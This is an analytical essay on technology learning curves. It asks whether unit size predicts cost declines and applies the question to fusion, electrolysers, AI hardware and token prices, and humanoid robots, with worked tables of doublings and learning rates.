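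*Fuzja jądrowa to ślepa uliczka. Koniec marzeń o darmowej energii* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes the method Tang and colleagues used. They looked at three traits of fusion plants: size, design complexity and how far builders must adapt each plant. They held 28 in-depth interviews with public- and private-sector experts about magnetic fusion, in which magnets confine a hot plasma, and inertial fusion, in which lasers compress the fuel. They then compared the traits with those of technologies whose learning rates are known, such as solar panels, gas turbines and conventional nuclear plants.

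Published accounts differ on how much customisation fusion needs. Spider's Web rates the need as high, while Flanakin, in *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?*, calls it intermediate. This disagreement doesn't affect fusion's place in the typology that Schmidt developed with Malhotra, which puts complex technologies in the slowest-learning group at any level of customisation. Flanakin reports that, according to Tang, the experts agreed almost unanimously that fusion is "incredibly complex".

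Unit size alone slightly favours the older assumptions over the more pessimistic forecast of 2% to 8%. On the *Joule* line, a one-gigawatt plant has about a one in four chance of a learning rate between 2% and 8%, and just under a one in two chance of one between 8% and 20%. To arrive at the lower range, a forecaster also has to give weight to complexity or to the poor record of nuclear fission.

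Fission matters here because Spider's Web describes it as the closest match to fusion and puts its learning rate at 2%, the bottom of the predicted range. Other estimates for fission run from strongly negative to above 20%. If Sweerts and colleagues entered nuclear power at about 10%, replacing that value with Healey's French figure of −28% would lower the line's prediction for a gigawatt plant from 9% to between 6% and 7%. His American figure of −76% would lower it to about 3%. Changing a single disputed entry can therefore move the forecast from the older range into the newer one.

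The range of 2% to 8% is also very narrow. If learning rates vary as much as they do in the *Joule* sample, the three traits would have to explain about 97% of the variance for this to be a 95% prediction interval. For the range to have even a 50% chance of containing the true rate, they would have to explain almost 80%. No set of traits is likely to explain that much when published rates for a single technology differ by 10 or 20 percentage points. The range makes more sense as an estimate of the typical rate for technologies like fusion, with a much wider margin for fusion itself.

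Still, the choice between the two ranges has large consequences. The table assumes that Wright's law holds from the first plant.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Plants built by then | Cost of the 10,000th plant, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 21 billion | 76% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 12,000 | 51% |
| 8% | 8.3 | 320 | 33% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 9 | 5% |

At a 2% learning rate, halving the cost would require building more than two fusion plants per person, so it would never happen. At 8%, it would require a few hundred plants, fewer than the number of fission reactors operating today. The predicted range therefore includes both a negligible fall in cost and a useful one.

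### What developers and modellers reply

Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of the American developer Commonwealth Fusion Systems, rejected the forecast a few days after it appeared. He told Reuters, in remarks quoted in Flanakin's guest post for an energy advocacy newsletter, that the researchers had no ties to fusion and had not contacted him or anyone building anything. He also said his company had already reduced the cost of every component, following industrial trends "that are not from the 1950s or 1960s but are from today".

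The complaint about contact is hard to reconcile with the 28 interviews, which included private-sector experts, though these experts may not have been building plants. The point about components is stronger. If developers make magnets cheaper before they finish a plant, the first plant will cost less than outsiders expect. That is a reason to estimate a lower starting cost, but not necessarily a larger saving from each later doubling.

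Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Scaling from research to reality* describes growth from one plant to 10,000 over two decades, a little over 13 doublings, so the last column of the table applies directly. Each plant would supply about 400 megawatts. The post cites Tesla, which doubled its car output in one year, and American aircraft production in the Second World War, which grew by 120% a year. Both examples concern how fast output can grow, but a company can double its output quickly and still save little per doubling.

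Reducing plant size from a gigawatt to 400 megawatts raises the predicted learning rate by only about 0.6 points. Spider's Web reports that competitive fusion would probably need new designs that are smaller, simpler and easier to standardise. That advice works only if these traits cause a higher learning rate, but the forecast can be accurate even if they are only correlated with it.

Energy modellers had already used rates inside the older range. Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fusion Too Late?*, cite one earlier study that assumed a learning rate of 19% and another that assumed 10%. In their own model of the European energy system, which predates the forecast by Tang and colleagues, fusion makes up less than 1% of capacity at the end of the century if capital costs stay high, but can exceed 800 gigawatts if they become competitive. Sophia Spitzer, the lead researcher, also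 works for the developer Marvel Fusion.

Fusion cost analysts are less confident than either side. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, call learning-curve models for fusion "poorly constrained" because no plants exist and nobody knows how large the market will be. They cite industry reports that expect the first commercial plants to produce electricity at $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour, and later ones at $60 to $100 after substantial learning. The smallest drop between those ranges, from $150 to $100, would take about five doublings at a learning rate of 8% and 20 at 2%.

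The same reports express hope for faster learning in high-temperature superconductors, which are used in some fusion magnets. Suppose that magnets make up 30% of a plant's initial cost and have a learning rate of 20%, while everything else has a rate of 2%. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 7.4%, near the top of the range that Tang and colleagues predict. After ten doublings, magnets are only about 5% of the cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by 3%. Fast learning in one component would therefore help mostly at the start, unless that component makes up most of the cost.

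Woodruff and colleagues also describe STEP, a British fusion programme that corrects its early estimates using the record of comparable projects. There are no fusion plants to compare, so the programme uses fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport infrastructure. This method adjusts the cost of a first plant for likely overruns and does not predict a learning rate. But it has the same weakness as any forecast from traits, because someone has to decide which projects are similar enough to count.

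### Electrolysers and the boundaries of a technology

A forecaster who has the correct learning rate must still decide which production counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) investigated this choice for electrolysers in *The structure of technological learning*. The stacks, in which electricity splits water, come in two main types. Alkaline stacks use a liquid electrolyte and fairly cheap metals such as nickel, while proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks need platinum and iridium. Engineers may learn something about one type from building the other, but the materials and much of the manufacturing differ.

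Atouife and Jenkins assumed a 20% learning rate for every stack and varied only which capacity counted as prior experience. PEM starts from about 1 gigawatt of cumulative capacity if it has its own learning curve, and from about 24 gigawatts if all stacks share one. Nearly all of the 24 gigawatts is alkaline equipment in the chlorine industry.

Projected spending is roughly 20 times higher on the shared curve than on the separate one. Cutting the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $60 billion of stack purchases on the shared curve, but only $3 billion and 9 gigawatts on the separate one. Reaching $100 takes over $890 billion and 6,180 gigawatts on the shared curve, compared with $41 billion and 287 gigawatts on the separate one. No plausible change in the learning rate could close this gap, because the rate would have to be almost 80% for the shared curve to halve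 the cost after only 9 more gigawatts.

The separate curve looks cheaper because doubling 1 gigawatt takes far less equipment than doubling 24 gigawatts. This is partly an artefact, since an analyst can make any cost target look closer by defining the technology more narrowly. But if Chinese and Western manufacturers really learn nothing from each other, each group has to pay for its own doublings, and reaching a target everywhere takes more total investment.

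Most of the capital cost of an electrolysis project is for supporting equipment, such as compressors, and for engineering and construction, rather than for the stacks. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for both. They calculate that bringing these costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt would take 54 gigawatts of projects in the United States if all such learning is local, or 189 gigawatts worldwide if it is global. The forecast they use has 10 gigawatts deployed in the United States and 98 worldwide by 2030, which is about a fifth of the required deployment if learning is local and about half if it is global.

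Atouife and Jenkins's assumptions about stacks and about the rest of the plant together change the projected cost of hydrogen by up to $0.75 per kilogram in the United States, where hydrogen from natural gas costs only about $1. These projections are scenarios, not forecasts, because Atouife and Jenkins divide future stack sales equally among four groups to make the comparison clear.

The study doesn't test whether small units learn faster. It takes its 20% from observed rates for modular, mass-manufactured technologies, so it assumes much the same pattern it would need to test. It does limit how much that pattern could lower costs. If stacks are 40% of a project's cost and making them smaller raises their learning rate by 5 points, the first doubling saves only 2 percentage points more on the whole project, and the gain shrinks as stacks become a smaller share of the cost.

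### A test on new technologies

Sweerts and colleagues fitted their line to all 41 technologies, so its R² of 0.22 measures how well the line fits those technologies, not how well it predicts others. For new technologies from the same population, the line's expected advantage over guessing the average learning rate is slightly smaller, with typical errors about 10% lower. For technologies from a different population, the line could be no better than guessing the average.

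Solar and wind power give a rough idea of how accurate such predictions might be. The line predicts a learning rate of about 19.5% for solar modules, but Glenk and colleagues found 39% for 2008 to 2019. For wind turbines of a few megawatts it predicts about 13%, while the newer worldwide estimates in Samadi's review are 2% to 8%. Guessing the average of 15.5% would have been somewhat worse in both cases. The line correctly ranked solar above wind, but the rates it predicted were badly wrong. This is not a real test, though, because both technologies were used to fit the line and their cost histories were already well known.

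A proper test would fix the predictions before the outcomes could influence them. Researchers could do this with historical data:

1. Fit the line only to learning rates available by an early date. The collection that McDonald and Schrattenholzer published in 2001 would be a convenient start.
2. List technologies that had reached the market by then but had not taken off, including those that later failed.
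3. Ask someone who has not seen their later costs to record the unit size of each at its first commercial sale.
4. Predict each technology's cost after the number of doublings that actually followed.
5. Compare the errors with those from two simpler guesses, the average learning rate of all the older technologies and the average for the same sector.

It is important to compare predictions based on unit size with sector averages because sector accounts for about as much of the variance in the *Joule* data as unit size does. If unit size does not predict learning rates more accurately, a forecaster could use sector averages and would not have to decide what counts as one unit.

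A test would need about 33 new technologies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the published one. It would need about 125 to show directly that the predictions have smaller squared errors than guessing the average. A test with ten technologies could easily favour the wrong method.

Electrolysers could test whether unit size affects the learning rate if manufacturers make both the small units that Remko Detz suggested in the University of Amsterdam news item and units of several megawatts. Both designs do the same job, so comparing them would avoid many of the differences between solar panels and reactors. But with a 10% random error in the first and last cost figures, the margin of error on the difference in learning rates falls to 5 percentage points only after the cumulative capacity of each design has doubled about seven times. A design that starts at 1 gigawatt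 would have to reach about 130 gigawatts.

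## What unit size can say about AI forecasts

Unlike fusion, AI already has a cost history. Developers publish their prices for each model, and researchers have several years of data on chips and data centres. AI forecasters therefore have less need for a proxy such as unit size, and they seem to have hardly used it.

### Learning curves without unit size

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, relies on other trends. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using. The group works out how much computing power this requires from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, or from the leading AI company's revenue.

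The simple version of the method based on programmers' speed has three inputs. One of the forecasters estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, which the forecaster treats as roughly a lower bound, the calculation gives 44 months.

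Some forecasts about robots use learning curves. In *Android Dreams*, a scenario about the robotics industry, costs across China's robot supply chains as a whole fall by 20% with each doubling of output, a typical rate for manufactured goods. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, forecast the number of robots from past production, factory construction times and the supply of parts, without a learning rate.

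*Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) may come closest to describing AI as "lumpy". It treats AI as a large technical system, a term that usually refers to things like railways and electricity grids. But a large system can consist of small units, such as a grid supplied by rooftop solar panels, so this description doesn't establish how large AI's units are.

### The forecasts of 1967

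An older finding suggests that computing may be unusually easy to forecast. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, using ratings from a panel of technologists and futurists. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. Accuracy varied widely across nine fields, and forecasts about computers and communication stood out as accurate.

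Nine fields are too few to show whether this success comes from small unit size or from something else that distinguishes electronics. The scoring also favours fast-moving fields. A forecast that something will happen by 2000 counts as correct whether it happens in 1975 or 1999, so a forecaster who badly underestimates the pace of progress can still score well.

*The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that projecting the trends of 1966 forward would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. The forecasts about computers were thus right about what would arrive, even though a projection of the trend would have underestimated the speed.

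Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation, later revisited Albright's assessment and considered the list of 100 innovations perhaps the easiest part of Kahn and Wiener's book to evaluate. Scenarios with many connected predictions are harder to score. The AI Futures Project has graded its own *AI 2027* and estimates that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the metrics and how they are combined, so in this case the forecasters overestimated progress in computing.

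### Chips, racks and sites

An AI accelerator, the chip that does most of the computing for AI, draws about one kilowatt. The largest AI data center in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The predicted learning rate on the *Joule* line is twice as high for the chip as for the site.

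| Unit | Approximate size | Predicted learning rate | Cost after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 1 kW | 19% | 12% |
| Server rack | 100 kW | 16% | 17% |
| Small site in Epoch AI's data | 100 MW | 11% | 31% |
| Largest operating site | 1,037 MW | 9% | 39% |

Choosing the chip rather than the site as the unit changes the predicted learning rate by more than 9 points. Errors in measuring the site have much less effect. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and an error of that size changes the predicted rate by only 0.2 points. Epoch AI also counts nearby buildings under one owner or operator as a single data centre, usually if they are less than 10 kilometres apart. Splitting a site in half would add about half a point to the predicted rate.

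Either the chip or the site could reasonably count as the unit. Manufacturers replicate chips, and a gigawatt site holds hundreds of thousands of them. But developers also add capacity by making each site bigger, as Wilson and colleagues describe for lumpy technologies. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world's supply of AI computing grows about 3.4-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *The token gap*, by the company Umans AI. That is also a doubling about every seven months, so the largest site's share of the total has stayed roughly constant.

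Unit size is even harder to define for software, because training runs, models and queries have no natural capacity in megawatts. A training run, in which a developer produces a new model, may use a whole site or a small part of one. A finished model is a file, and a copy of it may run on a single chip or on several racks. A query that uses a given amount of energy can occupy one chip for eight seconds or eight chips for one second.

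For AI hardware, we can estimate a learning rate from direct data, without using unit size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, attributes a figure of 37% to Epoch AI. If supply grows 3.4-fold a year and Wright's law explains the whole improvement, a 30% annual improvement gives an exponent of ln 1.30 / ln 3.4, or 0.21, and a learning rate of 14%. Using 37% instead raises the learning rate to 16%.

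These rates lie between the predictions for the chip and for the site, so we cannot tell from them which unit is better. They are also sensitive to how fast supply grew. If supply had only doubled each year while performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, the learning rate would be 23%. And if both series grew steadily, a simple trend over time would fit them as well as a learning curve.

### The price of a given test score

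AI services have become cheaper much faster than chips have. Gundlach and colleagues used test results and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of reaching a given test score changed over time. They calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) by the price per token, and included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

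For GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. For AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems, the factor was 11.7, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, it was 4.7, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data do not rule out a rise in cost. Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a five- to tenfold fall per year.

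At a learning rate of 20%, prices fall fivefold after 7.2 doublings of cumulative output and tenfold after 10.3. For prices to fall that much every year, cumulative output would have to grow about 150-fold to 1,300-fold a year. Umans AI puts the growth in demand for tokens at 7- to 30-fold a year, or three to five doublings. If cumulative output grew at that rate, a 20% learning rate would cut prices by a factor of only 1.9 to 3 a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that token demand appears to grow much faster than the capacity to serve it.

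Growth can be much faster over short periods. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March. At that rate, use would double 12 times a year, which would be enough. But the data cover only one marketplace and fall outside the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

Counting tokens may also understate growth, because a token from a better model is worth more. Dividing revenue by the quality-adjusted price is one way to correct for this. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. If the quality-adjusted price fell five- to tenfold a year, quality-adjusted output would have grown 50- to 100-fold a year, or 5.6 to 6.6 doublings. That is less than a 20% learning rate requires, even though Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing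 developers.

A higher learning rate would close the gap, but it might not reflect learning. Import AI, a newsletter, quotes a paper's claim that prices for a given level of AI capability fall almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises. That would give an exponent close to 1 and a learning rate close to 50%. But the same result would appear if buyers spent a fixed amount and got more for it as prices fell, which is the reverse causation that Nordhaus described.

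The breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues points to other causes. They compare all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, assuming that competition keeps profit margins on open-weight models low. They then remove the effect of better hardware and attribute the remaining fall in cost, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Hardware accounts for only a tenth to a fifth of the proportional fall in cost for the science and mathematics tests.

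(Gundlach and colleagues treat the 30% hardware gain as a 30% fall in cost. The title of the source they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would cut cost by 23%. Correcting this raises the estimate for algorithms from about 3.2 to 3.6, which does not change the conclusion.)

Unit size in watts could at most explain the hardware part of the decline in AI costs. Algorithms improve mainly through research, and a developer can apply an improvement to every new copy of a model at once. Serving more queries may help pay for that research and provide data for it, but this is quite different from how a factory worker gets better at assembling solar panels with practice.

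Even for a single test, the rate of cost decline varies more than unit size could explain. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving scores in the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. If output grew tenfold a year in both cases, the learning rates would be 64% and 15%. That difference is five times as large as the gap between a chip and a gigawatt site on the *Joule* line, although the models run on the same kinds of hardware.

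### A slower measure of the same prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline using posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of the same model, followed from month to month, fell by only about 7% a year. The price per token at constant capability, which Zhu estimated from models' scores on many tests, fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%).

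Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best offers for a particular test. Zhu's main index is a price per token, whereas the price of achieving a test score is measured per test. The studies cover overlapping but different periods, and Zhu finds no decline from January to July 2026.

The next table converts these results into learning rates, assuming that cumulative output grows tenfold a year. The last row uses an estimate for the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, which Zhu cites from Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI.

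| Price measured | Yearly fall | Doublings a year needed at a 20% learning rate | Learning rate if output grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, per token (Zhu) | 1.07-fold | 0.3 | 2% |
| Constant capability, per token (Zhu) | 1.67-fold | 2.3 | 14% |
| Given science score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3-fold | 7.5 | 40% |
| Given mathematics score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11.7-fold | 11.0 | 52% |
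| Given performance, cheapest route (cited by Zhu) | 13-fold | 11.5 | 54% |

At a 20% learning rate, growth in usage is more than enough to explain the fall in AI prices on Zhu's constant-capability index, which makes AI look like an ordinary manufactured product, but it is not nearly enough on the other quality-adjusted measures. A forecaster can therefore get almost any learning rate by choosing the price measure, and knowing the unit size does not help with that choice.

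The first row is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on practice. In the studies of wind turbines and memory chips, costs fell as firms made more of the same design. The posted price of an AI model hardly changes once the model is on sale, and nearly all of the quality-adjusted decline comes when new models enter the market. Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025. Practice may still lower developers' costs, but if it does, they have kept most of the savings as profit rather than passing them on to buyers.

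The price of a completed task would be more useful to a forecaster than the price of a token, because newer models often use more tokens per task. Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen. Estimates of the annual change in its logarithm range from −0.48 to +0.79, and every interval includes zero. Zhu has withdrawn the result for tasks reported in an earlier version of the paper.

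This is weak evidence against the faster declines, because they could hardly have shown up in these data. The data contain only one measurement of tokens per task for each model, taken in July or August 2026 and applied to all earlier months. They also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Emberson and Roodman's data. Even Zhu's per-token result depends on the capability scale. Six of the tests used to build the scale show signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those tests barely changes the ranking of models, but it lowers the estimated decline to between 29% and 32% a year.

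### Cheap computing and new capabilities

A fall in the cost of an existing capability does not determine when a new one will appear. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. Developers reached higher scores by using larger models and longer reasoning, and the added cost exceeded the savings.

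They also estimate how fast scores would have improved without higher spending per test. On GPQA-Diamond, holding cost constant cut the yearly improvement among the best-value models by about half. On the mathematics and software tests, it cut the improvement by less than a fifth. Cheaper computing therefore accounted for only part of the progress, and its share depended on the task.

The learning rate is more useful for forecasting when people will be able to afford a capability that already exists. If an AI does a job for $1,000 that a person does for $10, its cost must fall 100-fold before it can compete on price. That takes two years if the cost falls tenfold a year and almost three if it falls fivefold. At the 40% annual decline in Zhu's index, it takes nine years. If only the hardware improved, by 30% a year, it would take more than 17 years.

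The predicted learning rate affects when a capability arrives mainly by changing how much computing a developer can afford. If supply grows 3.4-fold a year, a fixed budget buys about 3 times as much computing after three years at a learning rate of 19%, and about 1.6 times as much at 9%. The largest sites double their capacity every seven months, so this difference equals about six months of growth. Choosing the chip or the site as the unit could therefore move a forecast by some months over that period, provided that computing is the limiting factor.

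Direct evidence on AI can change the same forecast at least as much. In the simple model of the automated coder, shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 brings the coder's predicted arrival forward by about six months. The forecasters get the shorter figure from surveys of Anthropic employees, adjusted for the unusually strong model that staff were using. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but their answers, unlike chip size, are about the capability being forecast.

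### Robots and construction

The relationship applies more naturally to robots, since factories have to build each one. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, also treats physical industry separately and discusses why the case for self-improvement is stronger there than in software. If robots help build robots, the learning rate becomes part of a feedback loop in which cheaper robots would expand production, lowering their cost further.

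If a humanoid robot draws about half a kilowatt, the *Joule* line implies a learning rate of 19%, close to the 20% in *Android Dreams*. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and think that output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable if demand surges at the end of 2027. Seven doublings would take cumulative output from roughly 20,000 to 2.6 million. At a 19% learning rate, the cost of a humanoid would fall to 23% of its present level, but the prediction interval for a single technology runs from 4% to 87%.

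Predicting a date also requires a growth rate, and growth rates differ far more between kinds of robot than predicted learning rates do. The table applies a 19% learning rate to every kind and is based on the assumption that cumulative output doubles as fast as yearly production did between 2022 and 2025.

| Robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time | Implied fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
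| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 34% |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 7% |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 6% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 3% |

Denain and Rivière doubt that the growth in humanoids is a reliable trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. For quadrupeds, they report that Chinese manufacturers charge over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics. This figure isn't a learning rate, because it compares different companies' products.

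Parts can also limit production, and a robot's size does not show whether they will. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went into humanoids. Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow, but a shortage could keep prices high for several years even if assembly becomes cheaper.

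Construction speed better supports the idea that AI hardware behaves like a granular technology. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Lovins and Dahlgren argued that builders of giant plants learn slowly because they wait so long to apply each lesson. That argument is weaker for a gigawatt site that builders can finish in two years and fill with identical racks. The rack or the chip is probably a better unit than the site for this purpose.

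But location can matter as much as size. Denain and Rivière put the fastest construction of a robot factory at 6 to 9 months in China, while equivalent projects elsewhere typically take two years or more.

### How far direct data should override the line

A forecaster can combine the *Joule* line with a direct estimate of a learning rate by weighting each according to its precision. The line's standard error for a single one-kilowatt technology is about 8.5 percentage points. If the direct estimate has a standard error of s points, the line should get a weight of

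8.5² / (8.5² + s²) for the direct estimate, and s² / (8.5² + s²) for the line

The last column of the table shows how much the combined estimate for AI hardware changes if the forecaster treats the site instead of the chip as the unit.

| 95% margin of error of the direct estimate | Weight on the line | Effect of choosing the site |
|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 59% | −5.5 points |
| ±10 points | 26% | −2.5 points |
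| ±5 points | 8% | −0.8 points |

With a random error of 10% in the first and last cost figures, the margin of error shrinks to about 5 percentage points after five doublings. At current growth rates, the supply of AI computing doubles five times in less than three years, so unit size should already count for little in forecasts of chip costs. Humanoid robots have been through fewer doublings at a meaningful scale, so the line based on unit size should get perhaps half the weight in their forecasts until manufacturers publish consistent prices.

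These weights assume that the line applies to the technology and that the direct estimate has no systematic error, such as error from treating prices as costs. They should therefore be used only for mass-produced hardware. The price of a given test score and the arrival date of an automated coder have no size in megawatts, so the line should get no weight in forecasts of either.
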